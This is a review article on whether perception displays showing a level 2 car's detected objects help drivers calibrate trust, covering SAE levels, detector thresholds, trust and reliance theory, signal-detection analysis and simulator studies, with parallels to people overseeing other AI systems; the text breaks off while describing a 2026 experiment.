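# Perception Displays and Calibrated Trust: Evidence from Level 2 Driving and the Oversight of AI Systems

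## What a level 2 driver supervises and what calibrated trust means

A perception display shows the driver of a partly automated car, in real time, what the car's software has detected around it, for example by drawing a box around each vehicle and pedestrian. Designers hope that drivers who can compare the display with the road will learn when to rely on the system and when to step in. Researchers who study how people work with machines call that goal calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. It matters especially in cars with level 2 automation, which steer and control their own speed but need a driver to catch their errors.

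### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, defines levels of driving automation from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 system helps with both at once. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, describes the driver's role at both levels as "You drive, you monitor." SAE's chart, which PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reproduces as a public handout, adds that people are driving whenever these features are on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

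Many countries approve level 2 cars under rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) leaves the driver responsible at all times and warns that the system may fail to recognise some conditions. Its original text requires the car to tell the driver whether the system is active, which manoeuvres are under way or planned, what the driver needs to do, and any failure or operating limit the system has detected. It does not require the car to show detected objects, so carmakers that show them do so by choice.

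Much of that list applies only to what the system has detected. For limits the system cannot detect, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to document them and justify why the car remains safe. A failure that comes without any warning is a silent failure. For instance, a detector that has never learned to recognise traffic cones produces no output for a cone, so the software gives no alert. A level 2 driver has to notice the cone and act unprompted.

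At level 3 the system does all the driving, but the person must take over when it issues a takeover request, an alert to resume control. BMW sold such an option from March 2024 for 6,000 euros. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, it let drivers do other things on motorways at speeds up to 60 km/h. At level 4 nobody needs to take over, but the car drives itself only within a limited service area. Level 5 has no such limit on where the car can drive itself.

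Level 2 is not a brief stage on the way to the higher levels. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, February 2026) reported that both companies were giving up level 3, which was expensive and usable in few situations, to concentrate on "level 2+", the industry's name for more capable level 2 systems. Mercedes has one that drives through city streets from starting point to destination. The company still classes it as level 2, so the driver has to keep watching with hands on the wheel (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*).

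In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car overtake without the driver's confirmation. ETSC, a European road-safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the driver stays fully liable while having less and less to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's delegate also worried that the extensions may bring level 2 systems too close to automated driving. A good level 2 car and a level 3 car may look alike from the driver's seat, so drivers can no longer tell from how the car behaves whether they have to supervise it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a gap between the SAE scale and how its users understand it, but concluded that a clearly better scale would be hard to devise.

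### From camera frame to box

Before a car can brake for a truck, its software has to find the truck in an image. *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (Yang, Inoue and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving simulator display that showed drivers the results of this step. The detector processed a 1,280 by 1,024 pixel image of the forward view 15 times a second, so at the simulated speed of 60 km/h, the car travelled about 1.1 metres between frames.

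Their detector was a Faster R-CNN, a type of neural network that works in two stages. The first stage proposes many rectangular regions, called candidates, that might contain an object. The second stage scores each candidate for every class on a fixed list, such as car, bus or truck, and for "background", and adjusts the rectangle to fit the object. The highest-scoring class becomes the candidate's label, and its score, between 0 and 1, becomes the candidate's confidence score. Several rectangles usually land on the same vehicle, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and discards those that overlap it heavily. It then removes every candidate whose confidence score is below a set threshold. The remaining candidates form the perception output, a list of objects with their classes and positions, and the display software draws a rectangle for each.

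The threshold hides from the driver how close each object came to being shown or left out. Suppose one frame yields a car with a score of 0.97, a truck with 0.52 and a cyclist, half behind the truck, with 0.48. If the threshold is 0.5, the driver sees identical boxes around the car and the truck and nothing around the cyclist. A traffic cone would also have no box if the detector had no class for cones, and the driver could not tell this from a low score. An engineer could lower the threshold to 0.4 to show the cyclist, but more boxes would then appear around shadows and signposts. Printing the scores beside the boxes would be of limited help, because a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that the detector is right nine times in ten. Engineers have to check that against labelled images, and neural networks are often overconfident.

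Perception displays come in several forms. Yang and colleagues put their boxes on a head-up display, a see-through screen near the driver's line of sight. Other designs colour the pixels of the camera image by class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, which shows the outline of each object and the extent of the drivable surface. Production cars tend to show a miniature scene on a screen. Tesla's scene, described in the owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, includes vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs, and highlights the objects that the car is responding to. According to the manual, the scene may leave out things that the system takes into account, so the car may have detected an object that is missing from the screen.

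The display's location also matters. The UN regulation requires the car to track the driver's gaze and to issue a warning within five seconds of the driver looking away. For this purpose, it treats the dashboard and instrument panel as not relevant to driving, so a driver who studies a miniature scene there counts as looking away from the road.

Two other kinds of interface often accompany or replace perception displays. A confidence display shows the system's confidence or reliability without showing what it has detected. A planned-path display shows the path the car is set to take next.

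### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for judging these displays comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. The review defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. A driver relies on a level 2 system by letting it control the car and stops relying on it by braking or steering.

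A driver's beliefs about the system affect trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the driver acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill can all interfere. A driver may distrust the car and still fail to brake because the hazard appeared too late, or trust it and take over for the pleasure of driving. Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A study that measures only one therefore cannot establish the other.

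Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. When trust exceeds capability, the person is likely to over-rely on the system, leaving it in charge while it is failing. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When trust falls short of capability, the person intervenes needlessly or refuses to use the system, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

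Resolution is a separate property that describes how far trust rises and falls with real differences in capability. For example, an imaginary system might cope with 90 per cent of events on a clear motorway but only 30 per cent in roadworks, with drivers meeting both equally often.

| | Clear motorway | Roadworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System copes with | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Driver A expects | 90% | 30% | 60% |
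| Driver B expects | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Driver C expects | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |

Drivers A and B are equally well calibrated on average, but only A is safe to leave in charge of the car. B's trust has no resolution, so B will watch too anxiously on the motorway and too little at roadworks. C trusts the system too much in almost every situation that matters. Lee and See add the idea of specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A perception display is mainly meant to improve resolution and specificity, since its content changes from second to second, whereas an owner's manual can at best correct a driver's average level of trust.

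A driver's mental model is their understanding of what the system can and cannot do. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that the variety of situations a driver has met improves this model more than distance driven does. Drivers tend to forget limits they have read about but never encounter on the road. The review also criticizes some researchers for still trying to maximize trust, regardless of how much the technology deserves.

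Situation awareness means noticing what is around the car, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. It concerns the road more than the driving system. A driver can have an accurate mental model of the system, knowing that its detector misses cones, and still fail to see the cone ahead.

### How researchers measure each outcome

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Participants rate their agreement with statements such as "The system is reliable", often on a five-point scale. Walker and colleagues judge that many of the methods in use lack objectivity, reliability and validity. One problem is that some questionnaires mix items about attitudes with items about behaviour. For example, the trust section of the questionnaire Yang and colleagues used also asks whether it is fine to use a smartphone or get sleepy while the system is running. The answers show what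 a driver thinks the system permits, which is closer to an intention to rely on it than to trust itself.

An advantage of testing drivers' understanding is that their answers can be marked right or wrong. Yang and colleagues set up their detector to recognise cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic cones, so they could check whether a driver's belief about motorcycles was correct. They asked separately whether the system could recognise an object and whether it could deal with it safely. A driver may learn from a box on the display that the system recognises an object and still be wrong about whether it can deal with it safely, because a car can detect a vehicle pulling out and brake too late.

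Researchers measure intervention by how quickly the driver responds. Studies of level 3 systems time the driver from the takeover request. A silent failure comes with no request, so Yang and colleagues measured the time from when the hazard arose to when the driver acted. Response time alone can mislead, since a driver who brakes for harmless things will also brake early for a real hazard. A full account of reliance must also include the failures that drivers missed and the interventions that were unnecessary.

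Experimenters often test situation awareness by freezing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking drivers where the other vehicles were and what they were about to do. Eye trackers are less intrusive and record where drivers look and for how long. But gaze is limited evidence of attention because, as ETSC points out, drivers can face the road while thinking of something else. According to the UN regulation, driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether a person's mind is on the task.

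None of these instruments measures calibration on its own. Suppose that drivers with a display rate their trust at 4.2 out of 5, and drivers without one at 3.6. Whether the higher rating is an improvement depends on whether people were trusting the system too little or too much, which can't be determined from the ratings. Nor can a trust score of 4.2 be compared directly with a success rate of 90 per cent, because they are in different units. Researchers can instead vary what the system is able to do and check whether trust and reliance change accordingly. An experiment from 1993 that Lee and See discuss shows that the level of trust is a poor predictor of the quality of supervision. Participants with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for those with a weak one.

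### Drivers and the overseers of other AI systems

Many people now do work like the level 2 driver's. A radiologist reviews a scan on which software has marked possible tumours, a baggage screener decides whether to open a bag that an algorithm has flagged, and a programmer approves or stops the actions of a software agent. An overseer is a person charged with checking, approving or stopping an AI system. In *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) extend Lee and See's account to such settings, where the machine serves as a decision aid, an assistant or something like a colleague. They observe that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they see it err, and cite early ChatGPT users who trusted its output before its invented citations came to light.

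Like the driver, these overseers are responsible for the work of a system that is usually competent but may fail without warning. Many of them also see some of the system's intermediate output, such as a mark on a scan, which could help them judge it. This arrangement is unusually easy to study in driving, because in a simulator the experimenter knows when the hazard appeared, whether the detector registered it and when the driver's foot reached the brake. A researcher who studies radiologists may wait months to find out from a biopsy whether the software's mark was right.

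## Why seeing detections could calibrate trust, and why it might not

The case for perception displays begins with how drivers learn about cars that don't have them. Walker and colleagues describe this learning as a loop in which the driver starts with expectations, relies on the system, watches how it behaves and adjusts their trust. They illustrate it with a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 people drove ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth.

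In this loop, a driver discovers a limit of the system only when the car reaches it, possibly in a crash. A perception display could reveal the limit earlier. For example, a driver who sees no box around a cyclist at the kerb learns that the detector may miss cyclists, even if this one never enters the road.

### A chain of six steps

For a perception display to prevent a crash in this way, six things have to happen in order:

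1. The driver looks at the display.
2. The driver compares it with their own view of the road.
3. The driver notices a mismatch, such as a pedestrian without a box.
4. The driver infers a limit of the system, for instance that it may not brake for this pedestrian.
5. The driver trusts the system less in this situation.
6. The driver brakes or steers in time.

If each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the previous one had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed 26 per cent of the time. Drivers can also avoid a crash without the chain, by watching the road and braking for the pedestrian. To be useful, the display therefore has to improve on what an attentive driver would have done anyway.

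Looking at the display takes time. With firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 60 km/h would stop in about 20 metres. If a stationary object were 60 metres ahead, the driver would have 40 metres, or 2.4 seconds, to decide to brake and move a foot to the pedal. A one-second glance at a dashboard screen would use about 40 per cent of this time. At 100 km/h, the driver would have less than 0.2 seconds from the same distance.

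People may also choose not to look at a display. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students could request extra information about how software had arrived at its advice. The information appeared without delay and added little clutter, yet the students requested it for only 39 per cent of decisions in one experiment and 43 per cent in another. In the first experiment, they tended to request it for decisions they had rated as difficult. A driver who thinks the road ahead is easy may likewise see no reason to check the display.

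A missing mark is harder to notice than a present one. In visual search experiments, a Q stands out among Os, but people have to hunt for an O among Qs. A driver also can't notice that a pedestrian has no box without first seeing the pedestrian. The display is therefore least useful for detecting failures when the driver is paying least attention to the road. It can draw attention to a pedestrian the driver has overlooked, but only if the system has detected that pedestrian.

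The driver often cannot tell why a box is missing, and the gap may last only a few frames. A visible box is ambiguous too, because the car can detect something correctly and still manoeuvre wrongly. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018), a review of interface design, observes that level 2 systems often indicate that they have detected the lane markings and still drive out of the lane. It also describes how a car may take a bend safely behind a slower vehicle, then fail in the same bend with nothing ahead to slow it down. A display of the lane markings could look the same both times.

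A driver who does infer a limit may adjust their trust by the wrong amount. According to Lucas and colleagues, people quickly lose trust in a machine once they see it make mistakes. A few harmless gaps in the display might therefore lead a driver to distrust everything the car does, when they should only distrust its handling of cyclists. Correcting people's trust directly may not help much either. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that trust calibration feedback did not improve how accurately people used an automated aid.

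Lower trust may not lead people to intervene. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer simulated ships away from collisions with the help of an imperfect advice system. The students' trust in the system correlated only weakly with how often they followed its advice. Carsten and Martens discuss a driving simulator study by Miller and colleagues that had a similar result. Many people who said in a questionnaire that the car could handle the situation took over anyway, and some who said it couldn't did nothing.

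### How much a missing box reveals

Even a driver who performs every step perfectly gets only limited information from the boxes. Suppose that a system mishandles 0.5 per cent of the objects in its path. Half of these failures are missed detections, so the object has no box. The other half are planning errors, in which the car detects the object and draws a box but responds badly. Of the objects that the car handles safely, 3 per cent briefly lack a box. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works. For 100,000 objects, they give:

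| | No box | Box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System fails | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| System copes | 2,985 | 96,515 | 99,500 |
| Total | 3,235 | 96,765 | 100,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of failure once the driver knows whether there is a box:

P(failure | no box) = P(no box | failure) × P(failure) ÷ P(no box) = 0.5 × 0.005 ÷ 0.03235 = 7.7%

P(failure | box) = 0.5 × 0.005 ÷ 0.96765 = 0.26%

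From a baseline of 0.5 per cent, the risk rises about fifteenfold to 7.7 per cent when the box is missing and falls by roughly half to 0.26 per cent when it is visible. A driver who relaxes completely on seeing a box will miss all 250 planning errors.

Whether the driver should step in depends on how harmful a crash is compared with a needless intervention. Suppose that a crash is 100 times as harmful, and that a timely intervention always prevents it. If the probability of failure is *p*, leaving the system in charge has an expected harm of 100*p*, and intervening has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Intervening is better when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Without a display, a driver with no other clues faces a risk of 0.5 per cent for every object and should leave the system in charge. A driver who has a display should step in whenever a box is missing.

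If drivers notice 40 per cent of the missing boxes and act on them in time, they intervene 1,294 times. They avert 100 of the 500 failures, or 20 per cent, and make 1,194 needless interventions, about 12 for each failure averted. On these assumptions the display is still worth having, since it reduces the combined harm from failures and needless interventions by about 18 per cent. But 12 out of every 13 missing boxes turn out to be harmless, so a driver who learns from experience may stop reacting to them.

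A perception display is most informative when missed detections cause most of the failures and the detector is steady. If engineers improved the detector until missed detections caused only 10 per cent of failures, while the total number of failures stayed the same, a missing box would mean only a 1.6 per cent risk of failure, with about 60 needless interventions for each failure averted. Reducing flicker would make a missing box more informative. If only 0.3 per cent of the safely handled objects in the original example lacked a box, a missing box would mean a 46 per cent risk of failure.

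### Two kinds of error

Researchers can express over-reliance and under-reliance as rates:

Over-reliance rate = failures in which the driver leaves the system in charge ÷ all failures

Under-reliance rate = needless interventions ÷ all occasions on which the system copes

In the example above, drivers who notice 40 per cent of missing boxes have an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent and an under-reliance rate of 1.2 per cent. The second figure looks small only because the system handles the situation so often.

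Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made under uncertainty, combines the two rates. It assumes that each situation gives the driver some impression of danger, and that the driver intervenes when this impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the driver's impressions separate failures from safe situations. The criterion, *c*, measures how strong the impression has to be before the driver acts. If *H* is the proportion of failures in which the driver intervenes, and *F* is the proportion of safe situations in which the driver intervenes, then:

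*H* = 1 − over-reliance rate

*F* = under-reliance rate

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to intervene.

A display can change *c* and leave *d′* where it was. Suppose that the boxes make drivers feel that the car has everything under control, without helping them to tell when it does not:

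| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes in failures (*H*) | 50% | 31% |
| Intervenes needlessly (*F*) | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

These drivers would make fewer needless interventions and would probably report more trust. If the system failed in 0.5 per cent of situations, their share of correct decisions would rise from 93 to 97 per cent. But they would miss 69 per cent of failures, up from 50 per cent. An experimenter who measured only trust or overall accuracy would count the display as a success.

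Tatasciore and colleagues observed a shift of this kind. In their first experiment, 73 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for a series of missions, with advice from software that was right 80 per cent of the time. On some missions, the students also saw a chart of the factors, such as rain, that the software had taken into account. If the software had overlooked a factor, the symbol on the map had no counterpart in the chart, much as an undetected pedestrian has no box. The chart did not improve sensitivity, but it made the students more inclined to agree with the advice. The criterion moved from −0.30 to −0.48. (The signs are the reverse of those above, because the researchers counted accepting good advice as a hit.)

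The same researchers also combined six experiments that used this task or a similar one. On average, the extra information raised sensitivity, but only because people accepted more of the correct advice, not because they got better at rejecting incorrect advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports the same pattern among 131 students. Acceptance of correct advice rose from about 86 to 91 per cent, while rejection of incorrect advice went from 72 to 73 per cent. For a driver, the equivalent would be fewer needless interventions but just as many missed failures.

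That experiment also tested the effect of labelling each piece of advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Students agreed more readily with highly confident advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their sensitivity did not change. The students were in a better position to check a machine than drivers are. They had up to 25 seconds for each decision and the advice was wrong a quarter of the time, while drivers have less time and see far fewer failures.

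### The agent transparency model

Much of the research on showing people how automation works draws on a model from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. In this model an agent is an automated system that acts with some independence, such as a military robot. The model divides the information that an interface can provide into three levels, which have nothing to do with the SAE levels of driving automation:

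- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
- Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

The levels correspond roughly to noticing, understanding and foreseeing in situation awareness, but an operator may not need all three. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. In the model, suitable information should calibrate trust, which leads to better decisions about when to use the automation and so to better performance. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, because information that exposes an unreliable system should lower it.

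Boxes provide only a small part of this information, since they do not show what the car will do next, why, or how likely it is to succeed. A car about to hit a truck because of a planning error could still display a perfect box around the truck. By the model's standards, a perception display would have to be combined with a planned-path or confidence display to support the decision to intervene.

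The model also allows for an outcome that the two reliance formulas leave out, in which the operator overrides the automation when it is wrong but makes the wrong correction. A driver who notices a pedestrian the system missed and swerves into oncoming traffic has not over-relied on the system, but the intervention has still failed. Experimenters therefore need to record how drivers intervene as well as whether they do.

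Tests of transparency have had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the model. Transparency tended to help people who had to accept or reject an agent's proposals, or who supervised an agent and could step in, usually without increasing their workload. Its effects were unclear when people only monitored the agent. Both car experiments were of this kind, so they provide no evidence about whether transparency helps drivers take over. The review also did not select studies for their measures of trust, and 12 of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the task.

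One set of experiments in the review suggests that the location of the information matters. In two experiments with licensed nuclear control-room operators, Skraaning and Jamieson used displays that put information about the automation next to the plant components it controlled, and operators responded faster and detected more problems. In a third, separate displays showed what an agent running the whole plant was doing, and operators detected fewer problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. The automation also differed in the third experiment, so location may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result is a reason to distinguish boxes drawn over the road from a miniature scene on a dashboard screen.

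Meta-analyses of automation transparency reach different conclusions. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that ten studies were not enough to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, as summarised by Pharmer and colleagues, found a large improvement in accuracy, along with greater dependence on the automation. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that performance improved consistently with transparency and that people found transparent agents more trustworthy, though greater trust is not in itself evidence of better calibration.

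### The problem of constant monitoring

Carsten and Martens object to the assumption behind many interfaces that the driver is a highly alert monitor who only needs more information. They cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In one of Carsten's simulator experiments, drivers were free to do other things while the car steered and controlled its speed on a motorway. Those who had already experienced automated steering watched a video for 43 per cent of the time. The more reliable a system seems, the less attentive drivers are and the worse the consequences when it fails. Automation thus tends to reduce the attention that drivers need to use a perception display.

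They also want interfaces that let drivers react by reflex or simple rule, because reasoning is slower and more prone to error. A driver has to reason to work out what a missing box implies. They discuss an early version of Tesla's display, which showed surrounding vehicles and lane markings, and conclude that it was better suited to building trust than to keeping drivers ready to intervene. They argue that it also drew drivers' eyes and minds away from the road, and might be more appropriate at levels 3 and 4.

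Carsten and Martens prefer level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel almost continuously, cannot be switched on where they don't work well, and sound a warning whenever they stop steering. They still recommend giving drivers some perception information, to help them understand what the car senses when it cannot cope, for example that it has lost the road markings.

Carsten and Martens base their case against detailed displays on what researchers know about attention, rather than on an experiment comparing drivers with and without such a display. They accept that level 2 cars cannot yet give timely warning of every failure, and an alarm can only warn of a problem that the system has detected. A perception display might fill this gap, because in a silent failure a missing box may be the only sign inside the car that something is wrong. Whether the display helps therefore depends on how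 often drivers notice the missing box in time, and whether the reassurance they get from the other boxes makes them less watchful.

### What experiments should find

If perception displays calibrate trust through the chain of steps above, experiments should find a pattern that mere reassurance would not produce:

- Drivers should become better at judging which objects the system can recognise. They should improve much less at judging whether the car can deal safely with those objects, because a box carries little information about that.
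- Trust should rise where the system performs well and fall where it performs badly. A similar rise everywhere would suggest reassurance.
- Drivers should respond sooner to a silent failure when the hazard has no box. When the car has detected the hazard but plans badly, the display should give them no advantage, and the box may even delay them.
- Drivers should miss fewer failures without making more needless interventions. Testing this requires harmless situations as well as failures.
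- Boxes drawn over the road should help more than the same boxes on a dashboard screen, especially when the driver has only a few seconds to act.
- If Carsten and Martens are right about attention, any benefit should shrink on long drives with few failures, and short experiments with frequent failures will overstate it.

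## Simulator experiments that show drivers the detected objects

The most direct evidence about perception displays comes from driving simulators, where researchers can make a detector miss a particular kind of object and check whether drivers notice. Yang and colleagues did this in 2021 with a detector that missed motorcycles and traffic cones. They randomly assigned 18 drivers, aged 20 to 25, to two groups. One group saw the detections as boxes on a head-up display fixed to the dashboard, and the other had no display.

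The automated car followed another car at 60 km/h along a simulated Japanese main road. For the first three-quarters of each drive, hazards appeared only in the neighbouring lane, where a car pulled out of a side road, cones closed the lane, or a motorcycle appeared. None of these could cause a collision, but they gave drivers with the display a chance to notice that it showed no boxes for cones and motorcycles. Near the end, a hazard appeared in the car's own lane and the driver had to act to avoid a crash. In one drive, a car pulled out too suddenly for the automation to brake in time. In the other, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a row of cones.

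### What drivers learned from the boxes

The drivers rated 18 statements about the system on a five-point scale before driving, after the first drive and after the second. Yang and colleagues compared the two groups' answers each time and calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. These are the results for half of the statements:

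| Statement | Before driving | After one drive | After two drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can recognise motorcycles | 0.82 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Can recognise bicycles | 0.22 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Can recognise objects other than vehicles | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| Can recognise pedestrians | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Works safely with motorcycles | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Works safely with bicycles | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
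| Works safely with cones | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Works safely when a vehicle suddenly pulls out | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Is reliable | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

Drivers who saw the boxes better understood what the detector missed, most clearly for motorcycles. They seem to have inferred that it also missed bicycles, which were not among the staged hazards. They did not infer the same about pedestrians, although the system recognised only vehicles.

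The groups gave similar answers about whether the car could deal safely with cones. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers without the display had learned about cones by encountering them in their own lane. If so, the display helped most with hazards that drivers had not yet had to deal with, where a perception display should have an advantage over experience.

The answers about a vehicle pulling out fit the expectation that boxes reveal little about planning errors. The car failed there because it braked too late, and drivers who had seen boxes were no better at judging this. But both groups had also experienced this failure, so the drivers without a display may have learned to judge it equally well from experience.

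Nine of the 54 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, more than the two or three expected by chance, but the questions overlap, so the nine are not independent pieces of evidence. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0009. Only the final answer about recognising motorcycles falls below it. The researchers also explained the display to the group that used it, so those drivers may have learned what a missing box meant from the explanation rather than from driving.

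Better understanding did not change stated trust. None of the six items in the trust section differed significantly between the groups after either drive, with p-values from 0.21 to 1.0. A driver who has learned that the car cannot recognise motorcycles has good reason to trust it less near motorcycles. But the trust items covered the system as a whole, so they could have missed such a specific change.

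### When drivers intervened

Yang and colleagues also found no significant difference in how quickly drivers with and without the display responded to the car that pulled out (p = 0.56) or to the cones (p = 0.64). If missing boxes worked as a warning, drivers with the display should have reacted faster to the cones. Some of these drivers said afterwards that they had been looking at the head-up display when the hazard appeared, which may have delayed their response.

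The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If each group had nine drivers, the test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The display could have made drivers a few tenths of a second faster or slower without the researchers detecting it.

In *Influences of Different Traffic Information on Driver Behaviors* (Yang, Saito and colleagues, 2024, first published online in 2022), the same group then studied encounters with oncoming traffic at intersections. They combined the boxes with a notice that an intersection was ahead. With only the boxes or only the notice, drivers let the oncoming vehicle get closer before taking over than they did without a display. With both, the group found no delay, and drivers felt significantly safer than without a display.

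Reassurance could explain the delay. Drivers who see that the car has detected an oncoming vehicle may wait to see how the car responds, which leaves them less room if it responds badly. It is harder to explain why adding the notice removed the delay, since the notice alone also made drivers respond later. Perhaps the notice prompted them to look up when the boxes were most useful. Chance is also a reasonable explanation until another experiment finds the same pattern.

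*Driver behaviors assisted by different human machine interfaces to avoid rear-end collisions* (2023) describes a third experiment, in which a motorcycle abruptly cut in near an intersection. Each of the 20 participants drove once manually and four times with level 2 automation, once each with no display, the notice, the boxes, and both. With automation and no display, they braked significantly harder than when driving manually. They braked significantly more gently with both displays than with none, yet kept a comparable time to collision, which is how long it would take to hit the motorcycle if neither vehicle changed speed.

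Gentler braking with the same safety margin suggests that the drivers responded earlier or more steadily. Eliminating a closing speed of 30 km/h over 10 metres takes a deceleration of about 3.5 metres per second squared, but doing so over 20 metres takes half that. The drivers also rated their attention to surrounding traffic higher with both displays. But because the improvement came from the combination, the experiment does not show how much the boxes contributed.

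SIP-adus' *HMI and User Education FY 2021 Report* (2022), from a Japanese government programme on automated driving, describes an earlier version of this experiment with 15 drivers. With both displays, the drivers kept a gap to the vehicle in front relatively close to their gap when driving manually.

The report also suggests that drivers may have misread a different display. The automated car in that experiment could not recognise traffic lights, but a head-up display used data from roadside equipment to show the predicted colour of the next light. All 16 participants stopped before the line when driving manually. With automation, they stopped before it in 7 of the 14 outcomes reported without a display, and in 10 of the 13 reported when the display showed the predicted colour. The researchers had explained that the display and the automation worked independently, but SIP-adus suspects that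 some drivers still thought the car would act on the colour shown. Drivers could misread boxes around detected objects in the same way.

### On the dashboard or over the road

Drivers look at the road less when using automation, even without an added display. SIP-adus' *HMI and User Education FY 2020 Report* (2021) compared ten young men's eye movements in manual and level 2 driving. They looked ahead for 659 seconds when driving manually and 528 seconds with automation. When they had a visual task on a screen, they looked ahead for 541 seconds when driving manually and 316 seconds with automation.

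The same report compared two positions for the boxes. Eighteen drivers drove with the dashboard display from the 2021 study, with a version projected onto the windscreen, and with no display. Eventually a motorcycle slowed down and moved into their lane. The windscreen projection made drivers intervene faster and raised their attention. The dashboard display did not speed up their interventions, but drivers learned more about the system from it than from the projection. SIP-adus gives these results only as brief conclusions, so the size of the differences is unclear. The results suggest that a separate picture is easier to study but harder to act on than boxes shown over the road.

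*The Effect of AR HUD on Enhancing the Driver's Trust* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this from a pilot study with eight drivers. The displays coloured other road users by how soon a collision might happen, so they showed risk as well as what the car had detected. Drivers spent 72 per cent of their measured viewing time looking at the road when the colours appeared on the instrument panel, 92 per cent when they appeared directly over the road users, and 87 per cent with a plain panel that showed only the car's speed and simple icons of nearby traffic.

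A head-up display can attract a driver's gaze without taking it far from the road. In the 15-driver motorcycle experiment, drivers looked at the display for longer when it included boxes than when it only announced the intersection. The 2023 version, with 20 drivers, found no significant difference in the share of time drivers looked at the centre of the road.

### Silent failures with boxes, a planned path or both

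*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested perception displays in a larger experiment that used only silent failures. The 48 participants were aged 23 to 42, had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year and were familiar with automated driving features. Twelve saw labelled boxes around detected objects, twelve saw the planned path, twelve saw both, and twelve had no display. The path was drawn as a green line covering the next three to five seconds, with shading to show the safety margin for braking and steering. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

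Every driver met six hazards on a loop through a simulated city. Three were visible from the start, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light and a set of roadworks. The other three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. At each hazard there was no alarm, the boxes display left out the hazard's box, and the planned-path display could show the car's path running straight through the hazard. The researchers had recorded the automated drives in advance, so everyone faced the same failures. Participants had already practised with one silent failure, using the display they would have in the experiment.

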